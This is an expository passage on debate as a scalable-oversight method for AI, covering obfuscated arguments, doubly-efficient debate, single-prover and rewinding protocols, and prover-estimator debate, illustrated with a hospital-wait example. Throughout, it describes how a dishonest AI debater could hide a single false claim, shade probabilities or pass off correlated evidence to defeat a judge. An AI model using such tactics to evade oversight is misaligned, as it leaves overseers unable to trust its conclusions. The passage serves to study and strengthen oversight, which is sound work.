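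Each further level doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After 14 levels there are 16,384 claims. Alice doesn't need to know which one is false, and she only has to write out the branch that Bob selects. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flawed subclaim may take much more computation than producing the subclaims did.

### Two cases for the same hospital system

Suppose Alice argues that the hospital system's pursuit of shorter average waits would never cause anyone who needs care to be refused it. She splits the claim across ten hospitals, ten kinds of patient, ten stages of a visit and ten decisions the system could make at each stage. This produces 10,000 small claims, each simple enough for a judge to assess, and her conclusion requires all of them to be true.

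One is false. At one hospital, the system would close the record of any patient who failed to answer a text message, and a patient having a stroke may be unable to read it. Neither debater has noticed this, but both know the conclusion is wrong because they have learned from the records of many other cities that when waits fall this quickly, some patients have nearly always gone missing.

In general, suppose that every claim splits into *q* subclaims, that this happens *d* times, and that one of the final claims is false. If Bob chooses at random, he has a 1 in *q* chance of staying on the right branch at each level, so his chance of reaching the false claim is

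(1/*q*)^*d* = 1/*q*^*d*.

With *q* = 10 and *d* = 4, this is 1 in 10,000. The city would have to run about 6,900 such debates to have an even chance of catching the mistake, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. Reading all 10,000 claims would take less work and would catch it for certain.

Now suppose that another city's system would follow up unanswered messages by telephone, and that all 10,000 of Alice's claims about it are true. Bob, who is now the dishonest debater, says he knows from experience that something is wrong with her case but can't say where. In both cities, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely enough to ignore, and another who says it is too likely to ignore. If the judge examines one claim, it is certain to be true in the second city and has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being true in the first.

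A judge who starts out thinking the two situations equally likely, then checks 1,000 different claims and finds no mistake, should be only about 53% confident that the case is sound. Checking half of the 10,000 claims with the same result would raise this to 67%.

No rule for deciding the winner solves this problem. If the judge accepts an argument unless the opponent exposes a flaw, the false case almost always wins, so soundness fails. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that the opponent says is flawed, the true case loses too, so completeness fails.

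Bob might do better in the first city by explaining why he doubts the conclusion. If his reason were short, such as a calculation showing that the hospitals have too few staff for the promised waits, the judge could check it and Bob would win. But his reason is a pattern he learned from many records, and Barnes told Filan that debate works poorly for this kind of knowledge. In principle, a debater could state how well a rule of thumb had worked on each half of its training data, and the opponent could dispute either figure. In practice, an efficient system will have discarded those details, so neither debater could say which figure was wrong. Bob's defence of his doubt would become another argument in which nobody can find the flaw.

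The same difficulty affects debates about how many high-scoring plans people would reject, in which Bob must choose the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. Suppose there are about a million plans, the debaters can count exactly within blocks of 1,024 plans, and Alice understates the total by eight. She takes her honest estimate for each half, reduces both slightly so that they add up to her false total, and does the same at every later split. Each figure is then too close to the honest estimate for Bob to know which half to challenge. If at most eight of the 1,024 blocks have a wrong count, his chance of reaching one by choosing halves at random ten times is at most 1 in 128.

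### Why debaters in P support trust only in MA

Before these experiments, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would not need unlimited computing power. A capable model might have compact ways of thinking about a problem whose full explanation in human terms would be exponentially long. It could spell out only the part its opponent disputed, and the judge could trust the rest because the opponent had found nothing worse.

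Obfuscated arguments undermine this last inference. If an honest debater may be unable to find a flaw, the absence of a successful challenge is weak evidence that the unexamined parts are correct. The judge can rely only on arguments that someone has the resources to check, which for debaters limited to polynomial time means arguments of polynomial length. The debaters could write out such an argument in full, and a checker using random numbers could verify it. The problems that a judge can settle this way are those in MA.

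A commenter on the post suggested requiring both debaters to write out their complete arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. This works whenever the full argument is short enough to write down, but it means giving up on judging exponentially large arguments by examining a single path.

The loss is considerable in practice. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their concepts let them reason in fewer steps, and they may trust those concepts because of experience. For example, an experienced hospital manager might be right to distrust a new admissions policy without being able to produce anything like Alice's 10,000 claims.

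Barnes and Christiano allowed one exception for large arguments that are robust, meaning that the conclusion is wrong only if many of the steps are wrong. If Alice's conclusion could fail only when at least 1,000 of her 10,000 claims were false, a randomly chosen path would end at a false claim at least one time in ten, and 22 debates would give a 90% chance of catching her. But they believed that many important decisions have no justification that is this robust or short. Arguments in which every step must hold are the least robust, and "nobody will be refused care" naturally leads to an argument of this kind.

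### Planted questions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob could expose Alice by testing whether she can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring debate, she implies that she can tell whether an interval contains a factor. Bob picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether one of the product's factors lies in a certain interval. This is a "trapdoor" question because Bob chose the factors and so knows the answer.

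If the copy gets it wrong, Bob can continue the debate on the planted question, where he knows which step to attack. If the copy gets it right, he has to return to Alice's original argument and choose a step there. The method works only if Bob can produce questions together with their answers, and Alice cannot distinguish these questions from the ones that arise in real debates.

The post gives a counterexample in which Bob can't meet the first requirement. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to find an input from the string. Suppose the question is whether any input, combined with a given text, produces one fixed output. Anyone can check a proposed input, but Bob can't prepare a question with a known answer, because finding even one such input is too hard.

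Planting becomes easy with a small change that makes the required output part of the question. Bob can then choose an input, run the function on it, and ask for an input that gives the same output. The ease of planting seems to depend on Bob's freedom to choose the output.

Letting Bob reverse a question whenever his prepared solution doesn't fit might guarantee this freedom, but the reversed question may be much harder than the original. For example, it is easy to find out whether a network contains a route of at most a certain length, but NP-hard to find out whether it contains a longer route that never visits the same place twice. Alice couldn't reasonably be expected to answer the second question.

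For the hospital system, Bob would have to invent admissions rules with a hidden harm and ask a copy of Alice whether they were safe. He could start from a harm and write the rules around it, much as he could start from an input and compute the output. This would test Alice on harms that Bob already knew how to hide, so it would show little about the text-message problem unless the invented rules were as hard to analyse as the real ones, and hard in the same way.

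A commenter pointed out that the copy of Alice could reply "I don't know", and that it might behave differently on questions the real Alice can answer. Irving replied that repeatedly saying "I don't know" would count against her only if the planted questions were known to be about as hard as the disputed one. He and his colleagues had not found a useful way to formalise this similarity in difficulty, and they were turning to a different protocol, in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims.

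### Whether such arguments are recognisable

It may be possible to identify obfuscated arguments by their form. A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but warned that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to justify in a debate. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that someone had avoided a simpler argument from energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looked like.

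Barnes was more hopeful in a later comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with factors of large numbers, but it may often be hard, and recognisably so. If researchers could show that such arguments are possible only in certain identifiable circumstances, judges could trust debates everywhere else. She proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument against a primality test and seeing what got in the way. Even for skills a model has learned from large amounts of data, such as translation, she thought it might be difficult to invent a lie that did not soon contradict itself.

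A reply to her comment pointed out that weak forms of obfuscation are common whenever the task is to find the best of something, since Alice can offer her best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Giving Bob more computing time and seeing whether the answer changes will often settle these cases. Factoring is harder because a search produces nothing useful until it succeeds. The same distinction applies to goals. A search for a faster way to run an emergency department may improve step by step, so extra time for Bob should help. But he may discover all at once that an unanswered text message will close a stroke patient's record, and until he does, he has nothing to show the judge.

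## Doubly-efficient debate: cheap judging when the whole argument can be written out

If an argument is short enough to write out in full, Bob can check every step before he objects, so he no longer has to guess which branch contains the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, on this idea. It is called doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less.

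### One transcript, one disputed step

The debate starts from a set of instructions that everyone can see. Some steps are mechanical, and others put a question to the human-judgement oracle. Suppose the city wants to know whether its hospitals refused care to anyone last month. The instructions are to take each of the month's 10,000 emergency visits, ask whether a careful person reading the record would say that the patient was refused care, and report "nobody was" only if every answer is no. The debate then has three steps:

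1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it by asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

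If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one entry in her transcript does not follow from the entries before it. Bob can find that entry by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing the results. If her transcript is right, any entry he picks will pass. So when each question has a fixed human answer, the honest debater always wins.

Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because however long Alice spent on her transcript, a false conclusion would require a false entry somewhere, and Bob would find it in one pass. The theorem therefore allows the dishonest debater unlimited time. For instructions with *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly more than carrying them out once. The 2018 theorem gave no such limit on the honest debater's work. The judge's reading time grows only with log *T* and the length of a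 single question. The number of questions put to people does not grow at all, so the city asks one person about one visit, however many visits there were.

The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress in the 2024 version of the paper that it doesn't assume the debaters will report those predictions honestly. People answer questions only during training. Afterwards, the two models still debate, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

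### When people give different answers

Residents may disagree about whether sending a patient to an advice line counts as refusing care. A second version of the protocol treats each human answer as if the judge had picked a person at random and asked them. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes.

The transcript can't continue without a definite answer, but if Alice chose the answers herself, she could pick unlikely ones that helped her case. The debaters therefore draw each answer together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. The answer is yes if the result is no larger than the probability Alice stated. As long as one debater chooses at random, the result is uniformly random and the other can't steer it.

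Bob may stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that one question, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her figure. In the caffeine review example, Alice might say there is a three-quarters chance that a person would see a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, she wins if close to three quarters of the people asked see one. If Bob never objects, the last entry of the transcript is the verdict.

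Alice could still shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over many steps the shading could change the conclusion. To exclude this, the theorem requires the instructions to be insensitive to small errors. Write *M*^𝒪 for the instructions *M* carried out with the oracle 𝒪. Then *M* is *K-Lipschitz* at 𝒪 if, for every other oracle 𝒪′ and every input *x*,

|P[*M*^𝒪(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*^𝒪′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · max_z |P[𝒪(*z*) = 1] − P[𝒪′(*z*) = 1]|,

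where the maximum is over all questions *z*. In other words, if no answer's probability moves by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability moves by less than *K* points.

The 2024 version illustrates the condition with a survey. Small errors in people's answers hardly affect the share who say yes, but a single changed answer reverses the result if the survey asks whether the *number* who say yes is odd. Any procedure with *T* steps meets the condition with *K* roughly equal to *T*, but the number of questions the judge asks grows with *K*². The theorem therefore saves the judge effort only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

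The question about refused care does badly on this measure. Suppose everybody agrees that none of the 10,000 patients was refused care, so that conclusion is certain. Now suppose that one person in 10,000 would disagree about each visit. The chance that all 10,000 randomly drawn answers are favourable drops to 37%. A shift of a hundredth of a percentage point in each answer therefore moves the conclusion by 63 points. Even smaller shifts have a larger effect relative to their size, and *K* is 10,000.

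The city can fix this by changing the instructions to ask 31 people about each visit and take the majority view. If at least nine in ten people would give the right answer about every visit, *K* falls to about 8. The instructions now call for 310,000 human judgements, but the debaters predict nearly all of them, so the extra ones add no work for the judge.

### What "constant" promises

The theorem says that the judge needs on the order of *K*² human answers. For a fixed *K* this is a constant, meaning that it stays the same however long the argument becomes. The paper also gives a formula for the number of people to ask about the disputed step:

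*r* = 192 *d*² log 100, with *d* = 150*K* rounded up.

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150. The natural logarithm in the formula is about 4.6, so *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million people for a single disputed step. The number is so large because the judge has to check Alice's probability to within 1/(4*d*), a sixth of a percentage point, with at most a 1 in 50 chance of a misleading sample. For the panels, with *K* = 8, *r* is about 1.3 billion. Without the panels, it is about two quadrillion.

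The city would do better to skip the debate and ask people all 310,000 questions. Under the printed formula with *K* = 1, debate saves human effort only when the full procedure would need more than about 20 million judgements. A single debate is also far from decisive, since the theorem guarantees only that a correct yes wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false yes wins with probability at most 2/5. The majority verdict of 101 debates would be correct about 98% of the time, but each debate might need its own sample.

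The figure of 20 million comes from the printed formula, whose constants are not definitive. The protocol also has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper notes that the Lean version uses different constants and advises readers to trust those if in doubt. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof establishes that the protocol reaches the right verdict, but the only resource it counts is the number of oracle questions. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it does not check the debaters' method for generating them jointly. Irving (2023) announced the project in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

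The first version of the protocol doesn't have this problem, because its constant is one question. The city could come close to that if nine in ten people would agree about every visit. The majority verdict of a panel of 31 would then almost always be the same, so the city could treat it as a fixed answer and use one panel for the one disputed visit. The enormous samples are needed to cover questions on which people are split, where a slightly wrong probability could change the result.

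### A plan as the witness

So far, the instructions have described how to reach the answer. In the witness version, Alice first proposes a solution, and the debate is about whether it passes a check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the caffeine review, but now the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning. Alice writes a plan for finding out and justifies each step. The instructions are to check that every step in the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then carry out the plan.

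The earlier guarantees carry over. If the human answers are fixed, the debate decides problems in NP with at most one question to a person, and if they are uncertain, it decides problems in MA with on the order of *K*² questions. The theorem covers the honest debater's effort only after the plan is available, so it doesn't guarantee that Alice can find a good plan in reasonable time.

This use of the theorem comes closest to a goal implication. Suppose the hospital system is asked how it would shorten the average wait. It says it will send patients with minor injuries to an advice line, text patients to confirm that they still need to be seen, and close the records of those who don't reply. The city asks whether this plan would deny care to anyone who needs it. Alice says no and submits the plan with the 10,000 small claims from her earlier argument.

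One of those claims, about patients who don't answer the text message, is false. Bob now has all 10,000 in front of him. He checks each one, finds the false claim and points to it, and the judge reads only that claim. This removes the obfuscated argument. Checking 10,000 claims would be far too much reading for a city official, but it is easy for an AI system.

The method works here because careful people could have verified the whole argument themselves, given enough time. The theorem requires this of every argument, which is a severe restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that AI reasoning should always have a version people can check, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, that version should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own. But the post acknowledges that "polynomially longer" may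 still be hopeless. If the number of steps is squared, for example, a million steps of AI reasoning become a trillion steps for people.

The post also considers a model that has learned quick rules of thumb from its training data. Spelling out the reasons for such a rule might take about as many steps as there are items in the data. Bob's suspicion that patients go missing when waits fall quickly is one such rule, and Alice may rely on another when she claims that nearly everyone sent to the advice line will get through to a nurse. She would have to go through the records behind that claim one at a time to put it in a form the theorem covers. She could save effort by leaving such claims unexpanded until Bob disputed them, but then the debate would be recursive again and the problem of obfuscated arguments would return.

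Many of the steps also concern the future. The oracle can represent search results and sensor readings as well as human opinions, but can't supply next year's readings. If the debaters dispute a forecast of what patients will do, the judge can only ask whether careful people would accept the forecast, and those people may be wrong.

Even a correct verdict applies only to the plan that Alice submitted, and the stated goal doesn't commit the hospital system to that plan. If the system later finds a quicker method, the city will need another debate, which it can hold only if it learns about the method in time.

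### Proofs without a second debater

Everything above depends on Bob, because the judge never learns which step to read if both debaters are willing to let a false claim pass. Chen and colleagues therefore published protocols in July 2026 for a single AI system that the judge does not trust.

In one protocol, Alice runs the whole computation and commits to the list of oracle questions and answers with a cryptographic hash, so she can't change the list later. She then gives a short proof that these answers lead to her conclusion. The judge picks a few entries at random and checks them against the oracle.

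Random checks are unlikely to find a single lie in a long list, so the protocol requires the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be false. If *ε* is 1%, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false answer. The number of checks needed is on the order of 1/*ε*.

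Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers being correct is unreliable. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people.

This suggestion barely helps with the claim that nobody was refused care. With one answer per visit, a single lie among the 10,000 is enough to hide a refusal. Panels of 31 help only slightly, because Alice can put all her lies in the same panel. Sixteen false answers out of 310,000 reverse that panel's verdict, so the judge would need around 19,000 checks, more than the number of visits. The panels worked well against the Lipschitz problem because that condition concerns tiny errors spread over all the answers, whereas here Alice can put a few large errors wherever she wants. Bob can handle such errors because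 he knows where they are and can point to them. An opponent is therefore hardest to replace when the claim is that some harm *never* happens. A claim that most patients were seen within an hour would suit the single-prover method much better.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs no robustness and only one oracle question, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so one check at a random point will almost certainly expose a false one. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, so the method might suit questions about the city's admission records. There is no obvious reason why people's opinions about what counts as refusing care would have this structure. Both this protocol and the hash-based one are secure only against cheaters limited to polynomial time.

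The single-prover methods also need a circuit, fixed at the start, that specifies which questions to ask the oracle and how to combine the answers. The city could write one in an afternoon for last month's visits. For a goal the system has not yet acted on, someone would first have to decide which harms to ask about, and might leave out the one that matters.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) greatly reduces the judge's work in the robust case. The judge controls the machine running the AI system, so it can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. No answer can depend on the other questions, so Alice gains no more than if she had fixed her whole list in advance. The method is again cross-examination, applied to a single system. It needs no cryptography and works even against a cheater with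 unlimited computing power. After reading the circuit once, the judge again needs on the order of 1/*ε* oracle questions for each input.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that predicts the digit from six visible pixels, and the circuit took the majority vote of its predictions over many random sets of six pixels. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the judge's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the circuit directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

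A majority vote over random samples is about as robust as a computation can be, so the experiment shows how little work checking takes when the robustness condition is easily met. It doesn't make the condition easier to meet for a claim that no patient was refused care. The protocol also fails if the system can store information anywhere the judge does not rewind. A system that runs hospitals can write to patient records, so the city would have to question a copy without access to them.

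## Prover-estimator debate: putting probabilities on the steps of an argument

Doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover methods need an argument that somebody can write out in full. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate, in which most of the argument stays unwritten, and made Bob's job easier. In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true instead of having to find the flaw in it, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

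*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates the idea with a software change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the author can say where. The reviewer can assign a low probability to each part being correct, and the author then has to offer something better, such as a good set of tests.

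### How the payments work

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws a yes or a no at that probability. Alice receives a small payment if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*_q.
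3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out. The computer draws true or false for each subclaim at these probabilities, and applies the agreed rule to see whether the current claim comes out true.
4. If Alice said "too low", her payment is proportional to the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. "About right" pays nothing.
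5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim. Once a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the judgement replaces the computer's draw.

The weight on each round's reward grows by a factor of ρ (rho) from one round to the next, reaching 1 in the last round, so Bob can't gain overall by lying early and telling the truth later.

Suppose Alice says that most of the city's ten hospitals see a typical patient within an hour, where "most" means at least six. In fact, all ten do. There is one subclaim per hospital, the debate splits only once, and ρ is 2, so the three payments have weights of ¼, ½ and 1. If Bob is honest, he gives the claim a probability of 100%, and Alice earns only ¼.

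Now suppose Bob says 50%. Alice's first reward falls to ⅛ on average, and she says his figure is too low. If he then gives each hospital its true probability of 100%, the claim is true, and she earns ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼. To stay consistent instead, he needs probabilities under which the claim fails half the time. It fails only when at least five hospitals fail, so he has to put some hospital at 75% or below. Alice picks that hospital, a person confirms that it sees its patients on time, and she earns 1 − ¾ = ¼. Either way her total is ⅜, and lying leaves Bob ⅛ worse off.

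### Hiding one flaw among many

The rules treat Alice very differently if she obfuscates. Suppose her conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and he links the subclaim probabilities so that exactly one subclaim is false in every draw. His probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice gets no reward from the first comparison.

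She now has to challenge one of the 90% figures. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 one time in ten, when she has picked the false one. Her average gain is zero whether she says "too low" or "too high".

With *q* subclaims, Bob's probability for a true subclaim is off by only 1/*q*. If Alice splits that subclaim the same way, his next probability is off by 1/*q*². In the earlier example, Alice reached 10,000 claims about the hospital system by splitting into ten four times, so Bob would put the last claim at 99.99%. If a person found that claim to be true, Bob would lose one ten-thousandth of a point. Unlike under the older rules, Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, but Alice would need to know in order to avoid it.

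Real obfuscation may be less tidy than this, so the general proof relies on a property called *indistinguishability*. Imagine two lists of answers to Alice's subclaims, one with the true answers and one drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if Alice can't run any test that distinguishes the two kinds of list, on average over the questions she faces. One test she can run is to choose a subclaim and say that Bob's probability for it is too low. If none of her tests work, she can't expect to gain much from any challenge.

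Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with this property exists by building him in stages. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that catches him, they adjust his probabilities to defeat it, using online gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. After a limited number of adjustments, no test catches him. Nobody could run this procedure, because it uses the true answers at every stage. The proof shows only that a fairly small Bob exists, and training would have to find him another way.

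### Stability

Bob's way of defeating an obfuscated argument also works against some honest ones. If all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can assign a probability of zero to the conclusion and 90% to each subclaim. Each of his estimates for the subclaims is then off by only ten percentage points, even though his estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong.

*Stability* limits how much he can gain from this. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within *ε* of the truth, his probability for the conclusion is within *ρε* of the truth, however he links his errors. Suppose a claim is true of all ten hospitals. For the conclusion that it is true of most of them, ρ is 2. For the conclusion that it is true of all of them, ρ is 10, because one error anywhere is enough to change the conclusion. The smallest possible ρ equals the fractional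 block sensitivity, a measure complexity theorists already used for other purposes.

The same definition explains why the payoffs grow. If Bob's probability for the conclusion is off by *e*, then his probability for at least one subclaim is off by *e*/ρ or more. The next payoff has ρ times the weight, so Alice can recover at least as much from that subclaim as Bob gained by misjudging the conclusion.

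The first version of the paper used a different definition, which led to an error in its main theorem. That definition measured Bob's errors in *conditional* probabilities, meaning his estimate for each subclaim given how the earlier ones had turned out. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning how likely each subclaim is overall.

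Suppose Bob puts each of the ten hospitals at 99%. If he also keeps every conditional estimate at 99%, five or more hospitals fail together about once in 42 million draws, so his doubts about single hospitals barely affect the conclusion. But he could instead say that the first five hospitals have a 1% chance of all failing together, and that the other five have a separate 1% chance of the same. Each hospital is still at 99%, but the conclusion now fails about 2% of the time. The first definition left out this kind of Bob, whose conditional estimates are badly wrong in rare cases.

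The correction also changes what an argument can achieve. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving described stable arguments as ones in which doubt shrinks on the way up. If Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he might believe the main claim with 95%. Under the corrected definition no argument can promise this, since Bob can always say that all the subclaims fail together one time in ten. An error can at best stay the same size as it moves up the argument, so ρ is never below 1. (The only exception is a rule whose result never depends on the subclaims.)

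### Independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving argued in 2025 that an argument has a stable version whenever each human judgement in it has enough independent evidence behind it. They construct this version by taking a majority vote over the evidence, following John von Neumann's method of correcting errors.

A vote helps only if the pieces of evidence can be wrong independently of one another. Three audits of the hospitals might look independent even though all three used the same admissions log. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can establish independence by asking the human-judgement oracle more questions, because independence depends on how the evidence was produced. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, argues that a dishonest prover could exploit this by passing off correlated evidence as independent. Its author does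 not work on debate and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does, but the general worry follows from what Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

Majority votes also help less under the corrected definition. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten subclaims, each settled by a majority vote of 31 people who all agree. This would be extremely reliable if errors were independent, but Bob can concentrate all his doubt on one panel at a time. A panel's verdict changes when 16 of its 31 members change their votes, so ρ is 10 × 31/16, or about 19, which is worse than the 10 without panels. The panels failed with a single prover for the same reason.

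### Knowing the answers

Alice must also know the answers to the subclaims she raises. Formally, she must have a single strategy that she can carry out and that correctly answers the main question, every subclaim in the argument and every small question at the bottom. She doesn't have to write out every answer, but she must be able to answer any part of the argument that the debate reaches.

In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving explained why stability alone is not enough. A known algebraic technique can spread the answer to a question over a huge number of related facts, any of which would count as evidence for it. This much evidence can make an argument for the answer stable, but the facts may be far too hard for Alice to compute.

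A reader of the post asked about the opposite case, in which Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have the same rules of thumb and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. Some condition like "B knows what A knows" is necessary, and Irving would not expect it to hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

Without that condition, Alice can again benefit from obfuscation. In the example with one false subclaim among ten, an Alice who knew which one was false would always challenge one of the other nine and gain 0.1 every time. An honest Alice with a true argument of the same form could count on only 0.01. So if the hospital system has planted a loophole itself, Bob needs access to the system's information, perhaps by reading its internal reasoning, because being equally clever isn't enough.

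### The two guarantees

Let *V* be Alice's total payoff and *d* the number of times the debate splits a claim. The theorems cover yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that people could in principle check step by step.

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, then an honest Alice expects *V* to be at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
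- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice adopts and any tolerance *η* > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly.

Alice is therefore guaranteed 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if she is always right, but can be limited to about four fifths of that if she is wrong a fifth of the time. The advantage of honesty depends heavily on the form of the argument. All the final claims in this table are true.

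| Rule at each split | Splits | Final claims | ρ | Honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten must hold | 4 | 10,000 | 2 | 1/32 |
| All ten must hold | 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 1/100,000 |
| Both of two must hold | 14 | 16,384 | 2 | 1/32,768 |

The first two arguments are the same size, but the honest payoff is about 3,000 times as high for the first. Splitting into smaller groups barely helps when every step must hold. The lower ρ in the third row requires more splits, and the payoff remains close to one divided by the number of final claims.

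Bob also needs a large enough circuit. The proof gives him one of size on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/*η*², where *n* is the length of the question and each gate may use Alice's abilities. The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because he keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims. It is 64 for *q* = 2 and about a billion for *q* = 10, so the theory treats *q* as a small fixed number.

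With *q* fixed, Bob's size grows only polynomially with the length of the question, which is the basis for the claim that he needs effort comparable to Alice's. But for the first row of the table, with *η* equal to a tenth of the honest payoff and ignoring the formula's unstated constant, Bob would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ gates for each bit of the question. The whole argument has only 10,000 final claims, so checking them all would be far easier. The formula is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained model might estimate probabilities well with far fewer gates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

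### Why instability costs only usefulness

Completeness requires stability, but soundness does not. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob can hold her payoff down even if her argument is unstable or no one can answer her subclaims. If her conclusion is true but all her workable arguments are unstable, Bob can also hold her payoff down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol then errs on the side of safety. They consider this unavoidable because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

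Alice needs only one stable argument, even if unstable ones also exist. Training should push her towards stable arguments, because those win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact accuracy of many imprecise judgements. They compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a review of scientific studies, in which the reviewers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. Requiring stability is less reasonable for a claim that something *never* happens, because a single exception makes the claim false.

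Developers can use Alice's payoff to check whether training has worked. If it stays near 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against a Bob who is playing well, the soundness result implies that nearly all her answers are correct. If it falls well short, either she is often wrong or her arguments don't meet the conditions, and either way nobody should rely on her answers. A high payoff against a poorly trained Bob would show very little.

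### Averages, leaders and followers

Soundness holds on average over a set of questions. The theorem guarantees that wrong answers will lower Alice's average payoff, but not that Bob will defeat every false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on each question. Bob's probabilities could be excellent across a thousand questions about hospitals and still be badly wrong on the one about text messages.

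The result about where training ends up also assumes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the follower, Bob, then chooses the best response. Alice must commit first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly testing it against a fixed strategy of hers. If stability and the knowledge condition each fail on at most 1% of questions, then at any such equilibrium, up to a small approximation, Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of them.

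If Alice changes her strategy, Bob's old strategy may no longer be good enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Li and colleagues consider the leader-follower guarantee much weaker than one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does, and they say training is more stable and tractable with the stronger kind. Their own protocol, from October 2026, has the stronger guarantee, and its soundness applies to each question separately.

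### How much the result changes

Barnes, who with Christiano had described the obfuscated arguments problem, responded at length to the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version kept it.

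Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked her why. He thought that if obfuscation now threatened only completeness, most people who knew of the problem should change their views significantly. He wondered whether her real concern was that the Bobs in the proof were too inefficient to matter in practice.

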